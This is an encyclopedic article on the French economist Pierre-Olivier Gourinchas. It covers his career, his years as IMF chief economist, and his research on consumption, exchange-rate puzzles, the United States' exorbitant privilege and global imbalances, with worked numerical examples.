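# Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas: career, research and years as IMF chief economist

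## Education, academic posts and the IMF appointment

Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas is a French economist who works on exchange rates, capital flows between countries and the role of the dollar. He was chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) from 24 January 2022 to 30 June 2026. On 1 July 2026 he returned to the University of California, Berkeley, where he holds the S.K. and Angela Chan chair of global management in the economics department and the Haas School of Business. His best-known research is with Hélène Rey on the returns the United States earns abroad, and with Ricardo Caballero, Emmanuel Farhi and Olivier Jeanne on why capital flows where it does.

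The IMF monitors the economies of all its members and lends to those that cannot pay their foreign bills. Its Economic Counsellor and Director of the Research Department is commonly called the "chief economist", as the IMF (2018) noted when an earlier holder of the post, Maurice Obstfeld, retired. The chief economist advises the managing director and runs a department of about a hundred economists with doctorates. The department prepares the *World Economic Outlook*, the Fund's main forecast report, which has full editions in April and October and updates between them. In the Reuters report *IMF appoints Silvana Tenreyro as chief economist, head of research*, Shalal (2026) described the chief economist as one of the Fund's principal voices on the global outlook.

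Two accounting terms recur in his work. A country's current account is its trade balance plus its net income from abroad and net transfers. Its net foreign assets are what its residents own abroad minus what foreigners own in the country. If a country exports 90, imports 100, earns 3 more on its foreign investments than it pays to foreign investors, and sends 1 abroad in aid, its current account is −10 + 3 − 1 = −8. It must finance this deficit by borrowing or selling assets. If its residents began the year owning 200 abroad while foreigners owned 250 in the country, its net foreign assets fall from −50 to −58, provided asset prices don't change. But if the foreign shares they own gain 10 in value during the year, its net foreign assets rise to −48 despite the deficit. Gourinchas and Rey (2003), in *International Financial Adjustment*, argued that such gains and losses are a key channel through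 which countries' external positions adjust.

### From Polytechnique to MIT

Gourinchas grew up in Montpellier and entered the École Polytechnique, the French engineering school, in 1987. His degree there was in physics, according to the IMF release on his appointment. He also earned master's degrees in economics from the École des Hautes Études en Sciences Sociales and in engineering from the École Nationale des Ponts et Chaussées, then completed his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1996.

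Gourinchas's thesis, *Essays on exchange rates, and consumption* (1996), is 292 pages long. MIT's catalogue lists Olivier Blanchard as the adviser; Ricardo Caballero and Rudiger Dornbusch also supervised it. Its two subjects have little to do with each other, and Gourinchas soon circulated a paper on each. *Exchange Rate Dynamics and Learning* (Gourinchas and Tornell, 1996) came first, and a working paper with Jonathan Parker on household consumption followed the next year. Judging by their subjects and dates, both papers probably grew out of the thesis. The acknowledgements in the published articles do not mention it, but they include thanks to Blanchard and Caballero in the Parker article and to all three supervisors in the Tornell article.

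### Saving over a working life

Gourinchas and Parker's *Consumption Over the Life Cycle* (2002) starts from a failure of the standard life-cycle model. In that model, a household that knows its future income borrows when young and saves in middle age, so its spending grows at a constant rate that depends on the interest rate and the household's patience, not on when its income arrives. Gourinchas and Parker checked this against data on just under 40,000 households from the US Consumer Expenditure Survey for 1980 to 1993. After they removed the effects of family size, birth year and regional unemployment, average spending by age still followed a hump, rising with income from about age 30 to 45 and then dropping well below it.

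Their explanation was income risk. In their model, a year's income is a permanent part multiplied by a shock that affects that year only. The permanent part grows at a rate that depends on age and is subject to lasting shocks, such as a lost career. They measured both kinds of shock from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that follows the same American families over time, and put the chance of a year with no income at about 0.3 per cent. Even without such years, income in the model can fall arbitrarily close to zero. A household that borrowed against future pay might be left with next to nothing to live on, so it never borrows and keeps a reserve instead.

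The authors estimated patience and attitude to risk by simulation, because neither is visible in a survey. They picked trial values, solved the household's problem backwards from retirement, and simulated 20,000 households over 40 years of random income. They averaged the simulated spending at each age and compared the 40 averages with the 40 in the data. Then they changed the trial values until the two sets were as close as possible. Economists call this the method of simulated moments. To the authors' knowledge, nobody had estimated consumption functions with precautionary saving this way before.

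Households change how they save between the ages of 40 and 45. Until then they are "buffer-stock" savers, who aim for a small reserve against bad years, spend most of a good surprise and cut back after a bad one. Older households save mainly for retirement, and this wealth also absorbs shocks to their pay. The estimated discount rate, the rate at which households mark down the future, is a modest 4.0 to 4.5 per cent. Young households hold little because they expect their pay to rise steeply, rather than because they are impatient. Even so, Gourinchas and Parker attributed between 60 and 70 per cent of wealth outside pensions to precaution.

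The simulated curve looks close to the data, but the baseline model fails the formal test of fit by a wide margin. Its statistic is 174, and anything above 51 is a rejection. A version fitted to the growth of spending rather than its level passes, and the authors suspected that the survey misses some household spending. More awkwardly, when a robustness check allowed for statistical uncertainty in the income profile, the standard error on the discount rate rose from about 2 percentage points to 121. The age of the switch is also unsettled. Marco Cagetti, using the same model with other data, found that buffer-stock saving lasted into the fifties for the median household.

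### Exchange rates and mistaken beliefs

Gourinchas and Aaron Tornell studied two puzzles about currencies. When dollar interest rates are above sterling rates, investors should expect the dollar to fall against the pound by enough to cancel the extra interest. In the data the high-interest currency often rises instead, which is known as the forward premium puzzle. The second puzzle concerns how quickly currencies respond to monetary policy. Dornbusch had shown in 1976 that an unexpected tightening should make a currency jump at once and then drift down, a pattern he called overshooting. Martin Eichenbaum and Charles Evans found in 1995 that the dollar climbs gradually after such a tightening and starts to fall only several months later.

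Gourinchas and Tornell (2004), in *Exchange Rate Puzzles and Distorted Beliefs*, derived both patterns from a single mistake. Let x be the gap between home and foreign interest rates. In truth a shock to x fades slowly: each period the gap is λ times its last value, plus a new shock. Investors wrongly believe that part of every movement is noise that will vanish next period. They therefore put only a weight k on what they have just seen, and 1 − k on what they expected before:

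new forecast = (1 − k) × λ × old forecast + k × λ × x

The forecast is correct when k equals 1, but investors under-react when k is smaller, and each period the interest rate turns out higher than they expected. They then raise their forecast, and the currency rises again.

As an illustration, if λ is 0.9 and the home rate rises by one percentage point per period above the foreign rate, investors with correct beliefs would push the currency up 10 per cent at once, and it would then slide back. If k is 0.3, the currency first rises only 3.7 per cent. It is up 5.0 per cent in the second period, 5.6 in the third and 5.7 in the fourth, and then starts to fall. During the climb, anyone holding the currency earns both the higher interest and the appreciation, which is the forward premium puzzle in its extreme form.

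Unlike many researchers on investor psychology, Gourinchas and Tornell tested for the mistake directly. They compared actual three-month interest rates in the G7 countries with published forecasts made three, six and twelve months ahead. Forecasters overestimated the temporary part of interest rate movements by enough to reproduce both puzzles. Gourinchas and Tornell could not explain why the mistake lasts, since investors who learned from their errors in the usual way would correct it fairly quickly. Their 1996 version had allowed for the possibility that investors are rational and the sample is short or the economy keeps changing. By 2004 they treated the distortion as given and took no position on its origin. They also assumed there was no risk premium, the extra return investors may demand for holding a risky currency.

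Şebnem Kalemli-Özcan and Liliana Varela confirmed in 2021 that forecast errors account for the forward premium puzzle in advanced economies, but found that they do not in emerging ones. A rival explanation, which does not require mistaken beliefs, is that investors are slow to rebalance their portfolios.

### Posts, journals and prizes

After his doctorate, Gourinchas began teaching at Stanford's Graduate School of Business. He moved to Princeton as an assistant professor in 1998 and joined Berkeley in 2003. In 2012 and 2013 he served on the French Council of Economic Advisors, which advises the prime minister. He won the 2007 Bernácer Prize for the best European economist under 40 in macroeconomics and finance, the 2008 Prix du Meilleur Jeune Économiste for the best French economist under 40, and the Kiel Institute's Bernhard Harms Prize in 2026.

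From 2017 he helped direct the international finance and macroeconomics programme of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main network of academic economists in the United States. He shared the job with Gita Gopinath until she left for the IMF in 2019, according to NBER's *Gourinchas Becoming Chief Economist of the International Monetary Fund*. He gave it up in April 2022.

His editorships overlapped with these posts. The IMF's biography *Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas* (2022, since updated) lists him as editor-in-chief of the *IMF Economic Review* from its creation in 2009 until 2016, managing editor of the *Journal of International Economics* from 2017 to 2019, and co-editor of the *American Economic Review* from 2019 to 2022.

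His work on the *IMF Economic Review*, the research journal published by the Fund's Research Department, did most to tie him to the Fund. He was also an IMF visiting scholar for the same seven years, so he worked with the department long before he ran it. By 2022 he had worked closely with its last three directors. Blanchard, his thesis adviser, was director for most of those seven years. Obstfeld, who succeeded Blanchard, came from Berkeley and later returned there. Gopinath, who followed Obstfeld, was Gourinchas's co-director at the NBER.

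### Four and a half years at the Fund

Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, announced on 10 January 2022 that Gourinchas would succeed Gopinath, who was becoming Georgieva's first deputy. In the IMF release, Georgieva gave his scholarship as the main reason, naming his work on global imbalances and capital flows, on the stability of the international monetary system and, more recently, on economic policy in the pandemic. According to the release, he had also widened the influence of the Fund's journal among economists and policymakers. He started part-time on 24 January, because he still had courses to teach at Berkeley, and went full-time on 1 April.

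The Fund announced on 1 May 2026 that he would leave on 1 July. His term was of ordinary length. Bloomberg Law's *IMF Top Economist Gourinchas to Step Down to Return to Academia* (2026) reported that recent chief economists had stayed between three years (Gopinath) and seven (Blanchard). In the IMF's statement, reprinted in Ada Derana's *Pierre‑Olivier Gourinchas to Step Down as IMF Economic Counsellor* (2026), Georgieva praised him for keeping the Fund's analysis rigorous through the inflation surge and the geopolitical tensions that followed the pandemic. Farewell statements are seldom critical, so this one gives little basis for judging the positions he took in office.

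Reaction outside the Fund was cooler. The Bretton Woods Project, which monitors the IMF and the World Bank, noted in *Pierre‑Olivier Gourinchas steps down as the IMF’s Chief Economist* (2026) that he was leaving while the Fund was reviewing both its loan conditions and its monitoring of member economies. It quoted Federico Sibaja of the campaign group Recourse, who said the design of IMF lending programmes had repeatedly overlooked the Fund's own research on the harm done by austerity. His complaint was more about the Fund's use of that research in lending than about the Research Department's findings.

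On 7 July Georgieva named Silvana Tenreyro to succeed Gourinchas. Tenreyro had taught at the London School of Economics since 2004 and was an external member of the Bank of England committee that sets British interest rates from 2017 to 2023. She took over on 10 August 2026, forty days after Gourinchas returned to Berkeley, and is the second woman to hold the post, after Gopinath.

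## The exorbitant privilege of the United States

Economists use the phrase "exorbitant privilege" for three advantages that the United States has as issuer of the world's main currency. The first is that the government can borrow cheaply, because investors accept a low yield on Treasury debt that they consider safe and easy to sell. The second is the freedom to run deficits, since foreigners are willing to hold the dollars Americans pay them. Gourinchas and Hélène Rey, an economist at London Business School, use the phrase for the third, the excess return on the country's whole external portfolio. This is the return Americans earn on everything they own abroad, minus the return foreigners earn on everything they own in the United States. Low Treasury yields raise the excess return, but poor returns on American-owned factories in Europe could eliminate it.

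Under the Bretton Woods system, which lasted from the Second World War until the early 1970s, other countries fixed their currencies to the dollar, and the United States promised to exchange their central banks' dollars for gold. Gourinchas, Rey and Sauzet (2019), in *The International Monetary and Financial System*, quote President Charles de Gaulle's complaint that the United States could pay its foreign debts in dollars it issued itself, while gold had to be earned. In February 1965, within a fortnight of that complaint, his finance minister, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, called this an "exorbitant privilege". The phrase appears in none of de Gaulle's speeches, though it is traditionally attributed to him. De Gaulle also complained that Americans were using the free credit to buy foreign companies, which is close to what Gourinchas and Rey later measured.

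### Measuring the excess return

In *From World Banker to World Venture Capitalist* (2005; final version 2007), Gourinchas and Rey started from a puzzle. In 2004 US foreign liabilities exceeded US foreign assets by about a third, yet the country still received more investment income than it paid. Returns also include capital gains, but the official statistics were little help in measuring these because they mostly recorded holdings at their original cost.

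The two economists therefore rebuilt the accounts at market value, quarter by quarter from 1952. They sorted assets and liabilities into four classes: shares, direct investment (stakes that give the owner a say in running a business), bonds, and a remainder that is mostly bank loans and trade credit. For each class they applied the same rule:

value now = value last quarter + net purchases + capital gain

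They took net purchases from the balance of payments and related official accounts. Where there was no official figure for the capital gain, they estimated one from market prices and exchange rates, using Treasury surveys to find out which countries and currencies Americans had invested in.

On this measure US net foreign assets fell from 15 per cent of GDP in 1952 to −26 per cent in 2004, turning negative around 1988. Current account deficits drove the long decline, but capital gains could outweigh them for years. Between late 1976 and mid-1980 valuation effects improved the US position by almost 10 per cent of GDP. American share prices rose by about 2 per cent a year in that period, while British shares gained 32 per cent a year in dollars and Japanese shares 18 per cent.

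The table gives average real returns in per cent a year, and splits the excess return into two parts.

| Period | Return on assets | Return on liabilities | Excess return | Return discount | Composition effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2004 | 5.72 | 3.61 | 2.11 | 1.97 | 0.14 |
| 1952–1973 | 4.04 | 3.78 | 0.26 | 1.23 | −0.96 |
| 1973–2004 | 6.82 | 3.50 | 3.32 | 2.45 | 0.86 |

The "return discount" arises when foreigners earn less on American bonds, say, than Americans earn on foreign bonds. The "composition effect" arises when Americans hold more of the high-return classes, such as shares, than foreigners hold in the United States. In each quarter:

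excess return = Σ m × (a − l) + Σ (w − v) × r

Here a is the return Americans earn abroad on one class of asset, and l is the return foreigners earn on the same class in the United States. The class makes up a share w of US assets and a share v of US liabilities. The average of w and v is m, the average of a and l is r, and Σ is the sum over the classes. The first sum is the return discount and the second is the composition effect.

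Suppose shares are 60 per cent of US assets and 40 per cent of US liabilities, and bonds make up the rest. Americans earn 8 per cent on foreign shares and 3 per cent on foreign bonds, while foreigners earn 7 per cent on American shares and 1 per cent on American bonds. US assets then return 6.0 per cent and liabilities 3.4 per cent, an excess of 2.6 percentage points. This excess is the sum of the return discount, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 points, and the composition effect, 0.2 × 7.5 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.1 points.

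In the actual data, most of the excess return came from the discount. Over the whole period, Americans earned 3.4 percentage points more on foreign shares than foreigners earned on American ones, 3.8 points more on bonds and just over 2 points more on loans and trade credit. They earned nothing extra on direct investment. Foreigners' real return on US bonds averaged 0.5 per cent a year, which is close to the free credit de Gaulle described.

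The paper's title refers to the composition of US foreign assets and liabilities. In the 1960s Charles Kindleberger and others had described the United States as the world's banker, because it borrowed short-term and lent long-term. By 2004 shares and direct investment made up about 60 per cent of US foreign assets, up from about half in 1973, and Gourinchas and Rey thought "venture capitalist" was a better description. They estimated that composition explains only about a quarter of the excess return after 1973. But it explains about 60 per cent of the increase in the excess return since Bretton Woods, because its effect had been negative when Americans held few foreign shares.

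### A debtor that earns income

A country that earns an excess return can owe more than it owns and still make money on its foreign position. Suppose its foreign assets are worth 100 per cent of GDP and earn 5 per cent, while its foreign liabilities are worth 110 per cent of GDP and cost 3 per cent. It receives 5 per cent of GDP and pays 3.3 per cent, so its net income is 1.7 per cent of GDP.

With assets A earning a return of rA, and liabilities L costing rL, net income is positive as long as

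L / A < rA / rL

In the example, the income disappears when liabilities reach a limit of 5/3 times assets. Gourinchas and Rey took this test from Maurice Obstfeld and Alan Taylor and applied it to average nominal returns. The limit was 1.30 with returns for 1952 to 2004, and 1.43 with returns since 1973. The ratio of US liabilities to assets rose from 0.73 in 1973 to 1.34 in 2004, so the United States was just past the first limit or not far short of the second. Because these returns include capital gains, a country can cross the limit while its recorded investment income is still positive.

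Gourinchas and Rey warned that investors might demand higher yields on dollar debt or switch to euros if they saw the United States approaching the limit. Either response would shrink the excess return and bring the limit closer.

### Two ways to correct a deficit

In the standard account, a country with a large foreign debt must eventually export more than it imports. Gourinchas and Rey, in the published version of *International Financial Adjustment* (2007), asked how much of the correction comes from returns instead. They began with an identity:

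net foreign assets next period = R × net foreign assets now + net exports

R is one plus the return on the net foreign portfolio. Gourinchas and Rey removed slow trends from the data and combined what was left of net foreign assets and net exports into one measure of imbalance, nxa. If a country cannot roll over its debts for ever, it follows that

nxa ≈ − Σ (expected return + expected growth of net exports, j periods ahead) / R^j

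where the sum runs over all future periods and R is now its long-run average. When nxa is negative, the country must expect unusually fast growth in net exports, unusually high returns, or both. Gourinchas and Rey called the first of these the trade channel and the second the valuation channel. Only the data can show how the work divides between them. In the published article valuation effects supply 27 per cent of the cyclical adjustment; the 2005 draft had put the figure at 31 per cent.

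A fall in the dollar helps the United States through both channels, by making American exports cheaper and by raising the dollar value of US assets abroad. In 2004 those assets were worth 85 per cent of GDP and about 70 per cent of them were in foreign currencies, while almost all US liabilities were in dollars. A 10 per cent depreciation would therefore have transferred about 0.10 × 0.70 × 85 = 5.9 per cent of GDP to the United States, more than that year's trade deficit.

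In the 2007 article, imbalances also predict returns on the net foreign portfolio from one quarter to two years ahead, and net exports at longer horizons. They predict the dollar's exchange rate from one quarter ahead, including in data not used to fit the equation. This was surprising because very few exchange rate models forecast better than assuming the rate will stay where it is.

When Gourinchas and colleagues extended the data to 2015, they still found the link with the dollar. A typical worsening of the imbalance (one standard deviation) predicted about 0.95 percentage points of extra depreciation in the following quarter. The imbalance explained 7 per cent of the variation in the dollar one quarter ahead and 52 per cent over three years. The three-year figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because 43 years of floating rates contain only about 14 separate three-year periods.

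They also argued that the valuation channel had become more important, as its share rose from 30 per cent in their re-estimate of the original period to 34 per cent. The trade channel's share fell from 63 to 41 per cent. But the share that neither channel explains rose more than the valuation share, from 7 to 25 per cent. They attributed the worse fit to the extreme asset prices of 2008 and the euro crisis, when the approximation behind the formula is least accurate.

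*International Financial Adjustment in a Canonical Open Economy Growth Model* points out that the 2007 result rests on an accounting identity, not a specific theory of returns or exchange rates. It therefore doesn't explain why foreigners would keep accepting low returns from the United States. Gourinchas and Rey drew their answer from the financial crisis.

### The exorbitant duty

Between the end of 2007 and early 2009, US net foreign assets fell from −$1.6 trillion to −$4.3 trillion. The current account deficit accounted for about $0.8 trillion of the drop and valuation losses for $1.9 trillion, or roughly 14 per cent of GDP. The shares and businesses that Americans owned abroad fell sharply in value, while the Treasury debt that foreigners owned held its value or gained. The dollar also rose by about 8 per cent, which reduced the dollar value of US assets in other currencies.

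In *Exorbitant Privilege and Exorbitant Duty*, first drafted in 2010, Gourinchas and Rey (2022) interpret such losses as an insurance payout. The rest of the world pays the United States a premium in normal times by accepting low returns on dollar assets, and the United States pays out in a global crisis. The United States made a second payout during the euro crisis, when it had valuation losses of about 16 per cent of GDP between late 2010 and mid-2012. Since 1962, US net foreign assets have tended to be lower when stock markets are more volatile, and the link has been stronger since 1990.

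An excess return of 2.5 per cent on assets worth 85 per cent of GDP brings in about 2.1 per cent of GDP a year. The United States' losses from 2007 to 2009 therefore equalled between six and seven years of this premium.

The theory assumes that Americans tolerate risk better than foreigners. Its simplest version has two economies of equal size, with risk aversion set, for illustration, at 2 in the United States and 5 abroad. The United States then holds 5/7, or 71 per cent, of the world's shares and finances the extra shares by selling safe debt. If world output falls by 1 per cent, American consumption falls by about 1.4 per cent and foreign consumption by about 0.6 per cent.

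In their 2025 slides, *Exorbitant Privilège and Exorbitant Duty*, Gourinchas, Rey and Andreolli fitted a fuller version of the model to the data. It reproduces the crisis loss almost exactly, but its excess return of 1.4 per cent is only about half the 2.7 per cent they were trying to match. It also needs American risk aversion to fall by more than half in a crisis, from 1.9 to 0.8, while foreign risk aversion rises to 4.9. The American fall is awkward because the 2022 paper cites a survey in which the risk aversion of an Italian bank's clients at least doubled after 2008. Gourinchas and his co-authors take the American figure to stand for anything that helps the US economy cope with risk, such as a stronger financial system, and do not mean it literally.

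Emmanuel Farhi and Matteo Maggiori instead explain the privilege as a monopoly profit that the United States earns as the main supplier of reserve assets. US monetary policy also contributed to the crisis losses, along with outside shocks. According to *The Dollar During the Global Recession*, when the Federal Reserve eased policy enough to lower US forward interest rates by one percentage point, US net foreign assets fell by as much as 18 per cent of GDP. This was partly because the easing made investors more averse to risk and led them to move into dollars.

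### How large is it, and will it last?

The most serious challenge to the estimates concerns how they treat unexplained changes in the data. The recorded value of US foreign holdings often changes by more or less than purchases and price movements can explain, and statisticians enter the gap as "other changes". In 2005 Gourinchas and Rey counted this gap as capital gains, which raises the measured excess return. Stephanie Curcuru, Tomas Dvorak and Francis Warnock argued in 2008 that this biased the result. They attributed the gap to misrecorded purchases and sales, and found an excess return close to zero on shares and bonds.

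Gourinchas and Rey replied by recalculating the returns under several assumptions. For 1952 to 2015, the excess return was 3.1 per cent a year if the whole gap was capital gains and 1.9 per cent if it was all misrecorded purchases and sales. They doubted the second assumption because it implied an error in the trade figures equal to about 15 per cent of exports, above the US Census Bureau's upper limit of 10 per cent. In a harsher test, they set returns on direct investment equal in both directions, because companies that shift profits to low-tax countries may inflate the American figure. This reduced the excess return to about 1 per cent. Gourinchas and Rey make a good case that the excess return exists, but a range of 1 to 3 per cent is wide for such an important number.

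The claim that the privilege grew after Bretton Woods is less well supported. The 2005 paper estimated that it rose from 0.3 to 3.3 per cent. In the 2022 paper's preferred estimates, it was almost unchanged, at 2.6 per cent before 1973 and 2.5 per cent after. In the 2025 slides it rises again, from 1.3 to 3.1 per cent, but only from 1.25 to 1.6 per cent if the gap consists of misrecorded purchases and sales. The two papers may differ partly because the later one leaves out US gold reserves. Gold paid no interest and had a fixed dollar price for most of the Bretton Woods period, so including it would have lowered the early return on assets.

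The privilege may not be unique to the United States either. In *Losing Our Marbles in the New Century?*, Meissner and Taylor compared the income that G7 countries earned on foreign assets with what they paid on liabilities, leaving out capital gains. The American advantage was worth about 0.5 per cent of GDP between 1981 and 2003, and Japan and the United Kingdom had similar ones. If these estimates are right, issuing the main reserve currency cannot be the whole explanation. The privilege also seems to give the United States only modest extra room to borrow. In a later model of US external adjustment, it raises the country's long-run foreign debt by only about 3 per cent of GDP.

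More recently, Andrew Atkeson, Jonathan Heathcote and Fabrizio Perri have argued that the privilege has ended. They point to the long rise in US share prices relative to foreign ones since the financial crisis. Foreigners own a large part of US companies, so this rise increased the value of US liabilities faster than that of US assets, the reverse of what happened in the late 1970s. Whether the change is permanent depends on why share prices rose. If the cause was an unexpected jump in US profits, foreign shareholders made a one-off gain, and the returns they can expect in future need not change.

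Gourinchas and his co-authors have left open whether the privilege is declining. The 2025 slides put the excess return at 1.5 to 2.7 per cent a year, but those averages stop at the end of 2015, although the underlying data run to 2021. The slides cover the later years only in a chart of five- and ten-year averages, under a question heading about whether the privilege is in "secular decline". Gourinchas and his colleagues stress that returns should be judged over long periods, which is reasonable given how much they swing, but this also means that the older figures should not be quoted as the size of the privilege today. In their model the duty, at least, grows as the US share of the world economy shrinks, because the United States has to insure a rest of the world that is larger relative to its own economy.

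Stephen Miran, who chaired President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers in 2025, doubts that reserve status is much of a privilege. In a 2024 paper quoted in the slides, he argued that it makes borrowing only modestly cheaper and "confers the burden of an overvalued currency" on American exporters, in return for geopolitical power. His argument concerns borrowing costs and the strong dollar, so it can be right even if the excess return is large, since American investors can earn high returns on foreign shares while American manufacturers lose orders. The weaker dollar that Miran wanted would help exporters and, through the valuation channel, give the United States a capital gain at its creditors' expense.

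## Global imbalances, safe assets and the dollar

The excess return reduced the cost of US deficits, but it does not explain why other countries were so willing to finance them. By 2004 the US current account deficit exceeded $600 billion a year. Borrowing on that scale should have required higher interest rates, yet long-term real rates had been falling for a decade and kept falling when central banks tried to raise them. Japan and continental Europe had run surpluses through the 1990s, and emerging Asia and the commodity exporters joined them at the end of that decade. Many of these lenders were poorer than the United States, whereas textbook theory predicts that capital will flow to countries where it is scarce.

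Global imbalances are large and lasting deficits in some countries, matched by surpluses in others. *Global Imbalances Reconsidered* (Liang and Gallagher, 2026) puts them at 5.5 per cent of world GDP in 2006, 2.8 per cent in 2019 and 3.7 per cent in 2025. These figures measure annual flows and exclude valuation effects. Net foreign positions, which include those effects, rose from 26.5 to 53.8 per cent of world GDP between 2006 and 2025, because even the smaller deficits kept adding to debts and the long rise in US share prices widened the positions further.

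### A shortage of assets

In *An Equilibrium Model of “Global Imbalances” and Low Interest Rates* (2008), Caballero, Farhi and Gourinchas began their explanation of the global imbalances of the 2000s with financial markets, whereas most others began with American spending or trade. They argued that the United States was good at producing assets in which people could safely store their savings, and that other regions lacked such assets.

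Their model assumes that only a share δ of a country's income can back assets that people buy and sell. A shareholder has a claim on a company's profits, but workers cannot sell shares in their future wages, and in many countries managers or governments can divert profits before they reach shareholders. Secure property rights and well-run financial markets increase δ.

People also need somewhere to put their wealth. In the model they receive an income at birth, save all of it, and spend everything when they die. A fraction θ of the population dies each year, so the country spends a fraction θ of its wealth each year. Because spending must equal output X, total wealth is X/θ.

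Tradable assets are the only way to save, so their total value must also be X/θ. They pay out δX a year, which is a yield of δθ, and their price grows with output at the rate g. The interest rate in a closed economy is therefore

r = g + δθ

When δ falls, the same savings buy claims on a smaller stream of payments, so the return drops. This result holds because, in the model, much of the income that nobody can trade belongs to people who have not been born yet. If today's savers owned all of it, a fall in δ would leave them with more untradable future income, they would want fewer assets, and the interest rate would not change.

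Caballero and colleagues set θ at 0.25, because American households own about four years' worth of output, and g at 3 per cent. With δ at 0.12 the interest rate is 0.03 + 0.12 × 0.25 = 6 per cent. They then divided the world into two regions that are identical at first. The United States, Britain and Australia produce 70 per cent of output, and the emerging and oil-producing countries produce 30 per cent. A financial crisis in the emerging region reveals that its assets are less sound than investors believed, and δ there falls to 0.08. The average δ for the world becomes 0.7 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.108, and the world interest rate falls to

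r = 0.03 + 0.108 × 0.25 = 5.7 per cent

In the long run, a region's assets are worth δ / (r − g) years of its output, and its savers' wealth is worth (1 − δ) / (g + θ − r) years. The table shows the calculation.

| Region | δ | Value of its assets | Wealth of its savers | Net foreign assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, before the crisis | 0.12 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0 |
| US region, after | 0.12 | 4.44 | 3.95 | −0.50 |
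| Emerging region, after | 0.08 | 2.96 | 4.13 | +1.16 |

The US region ends up owing half a year's output. Because its output grows by 3 per cent a year, the debt can grow at that pace for ever without rising relative to output, which allows a permanent current account deficit of 0.03 × 0.50 = 1.5 per cent of output. The region eventually runs a trade surplus of about 1.3 per cent of output, but interest on the debt costs 2.8 per cent. Lower interest rates make American assets more valuable and their owners spend more, so this can happen without any change in American policy or habits.

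Fast growth abroad makes the deficit larger, whereas the usual prediction is that capital flows to fast-growing economies. A fast-growing region that cannot create many assets adds to the world's savings faster than to its supply of assets. In one simulation the emerging region grows at 4.5 per cent a year, with δ at 0.05 and θ at 0.20. On its own it would have an interest rate of 5.5 per cent, below the 6 per cent available elsewhere, so capital leaves when the region opens to capital flows.

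The model fits the data only loosely. For 1997 to 2006, a version with both the Japanese crash of 1990 and the Asian crisis produces an average US deficit of 7.0 per cent of output, when the actual figure was 4.3 per cent. Its interest rate falls by about half a percentage point, compared with an actual fall of roughly one and a half. Gourinchas and his co-authors attributed most of this mismatch to the model's assumption that capital moves freely, and claimed only to get the order of magnitude right. Net foreign debt is further off, at 73 per cent of output in the model and 18 per cent in the data. The model leaves out the capital gains that Gourinchas was measuring with Rey, which probably explain some of that gap.

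### Saving glut, budget deficits or reserves?

In 2005 Ben Bernanke, then a Federal Reserve governor, blamed a "global saving glut" in Asia and the oil-exporting countries. In the model this would be a lower θ in the emerging region. It is hard to distinguish from a lower δ because, under the formula, either one reduces the interest rate and sends capital to the United States.

Asset prices help to tell these explanations apart. If Asians had simply wanted to save more, they would have bid up the price of local shares. Instead, between July 1997 and June 1999, share prices measured in dollars fell by 16 per cent in Hong Kong, 5 per cent in Korea and 62 per cent in Indonesia. These falls are good evidence about the sudden turn in capital flows at the end of the 1990s, but much weaker evidence about the following decade, when China's high saving mattered more. Caballero and colleagues accepted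 high saving as a slower force that was gaining importance.

Other economists attributed the imbalances to US fiscal and monetary policy. Large budget deficits raise national spending and widen the current account deficit, but in the model they also push interest rates up. Gourinchas and his co-authors thought this described the 1980s better than the 2000s. Loose monetary policy could explain low interest rates, but long-term rates stayed low after the Federal Reserve began raising short-term rates in 2004.

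Michael Dooley, David Folkerts-Landau and Peter Garber instead blamed the imbalances on Asian governments, which bought dollars to hold down their currencies and support their exporters. Caballero, Farhi and Gourinchas replied that total capital flows in and out of the United States were about ten times as large as official purchases. This is not a strong answer, because the imbalance is a net flow, and official purchases can be a large part of that even when they are a small part of all transactions. Their better reply was that Asian central banks paid for many of the dollars by selling bonds at home, so local savers indirectly owned the reserves.

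In the abstract of their 2006 draft, Caballero and colleagues wrote that the model "does not augur any catastrophic event" unless conditions changed a great deal. The published article of March 2008 added a warning that if investors came to doubt the soundness of US financial markets, capital inflows would slow, interest rates would fall further and the dollar would weaken for a long time. Investors did lose confidence that autumn. Interest rates fell and the imbalances narrowed, but the dollar rose. The model could not have predicted this because it has only one kind of American asset, and in the crisis investors moved from mortgage securities to Treasury bonds.

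### Safe assets at zero interest rates

After the crisis, the three economists narrowed their argument to safe assets, which investors expect to keep their value when other assets fall. Frightened investors wanted more of them, but the supply had shrunk because few people still considered mortgage securities or Greek government bonds safe.

When safe assets are in short supply, the interest rate normally falls until people are content with the assets available. In *Global Imbalances and Currency Wars at the ZLB*, Caballero, Farhi and Gourinchas examine what happens when it cannot fall any further. The ZLB, or zero lower bound, is the point near zero below which central banks struggle to push rates because people can hold cash instead. At that point income has to fall, causing a recession. As a simplified example, suppose people want to hold safe assets worth one year's income, and the supply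 is 5 per cent short. With the interest rate stuck, their incomes must fall by 5 per cent before the supply meets their demand.

A country in this trap that runs a current account surplus buys other countries' assets but too few of their goods, and can pull them into the same trap. Devaluation helps a country only by taking demand from others, which is why the title refers to "currency wars".

When interest rates are at zero, countries that issue reserve currencies tend to suffer more than their share of a global slump, which Gourinchas and his co-authors called the "reserve currency paradox". Demand for these countries' assets keeps their currencies strong and reduces their exporters' orders, and their central banks cannot cut rates to compensate. This lends some support to Stephen Miran's complaint that reserve status burdens American industry, but only for periods when rates are near zero.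 US rates rose from that level in 2022, so the theory describes the 2010s better than the present.

The convenience yield, the extra return that investors give up to hold Treasury bonds, is a rough gauge of how scarce safe assets are. This yield has fallen, according to slides by Barry Eichengreen (2026), an economic historian at Berkeley. Either the shortage has eased as the US government has borrowed more, or investors now think less of its debt.

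### Capital and growth in poorer countries

Gourinchas also studied capital flows from the side of the countries receiving them, with Olivier Jeanne, who worked in the IMF's Research Department until 2008. In 2006 they calculated that a typical developing country gains about as much from opening fully to foreign capital as from a permanent 1 per cent rise in consumption, which is very little compared with the effect of a growth miracle. In their model, foreign capital lets a country build factories sooner, but the country would eventually have saved enough to build them anyway. Its main handicap is low productivity, which they assume foreign money does nothing to improve. Their estimate would be too low if foreign investors bring better management or force local banks to reform.

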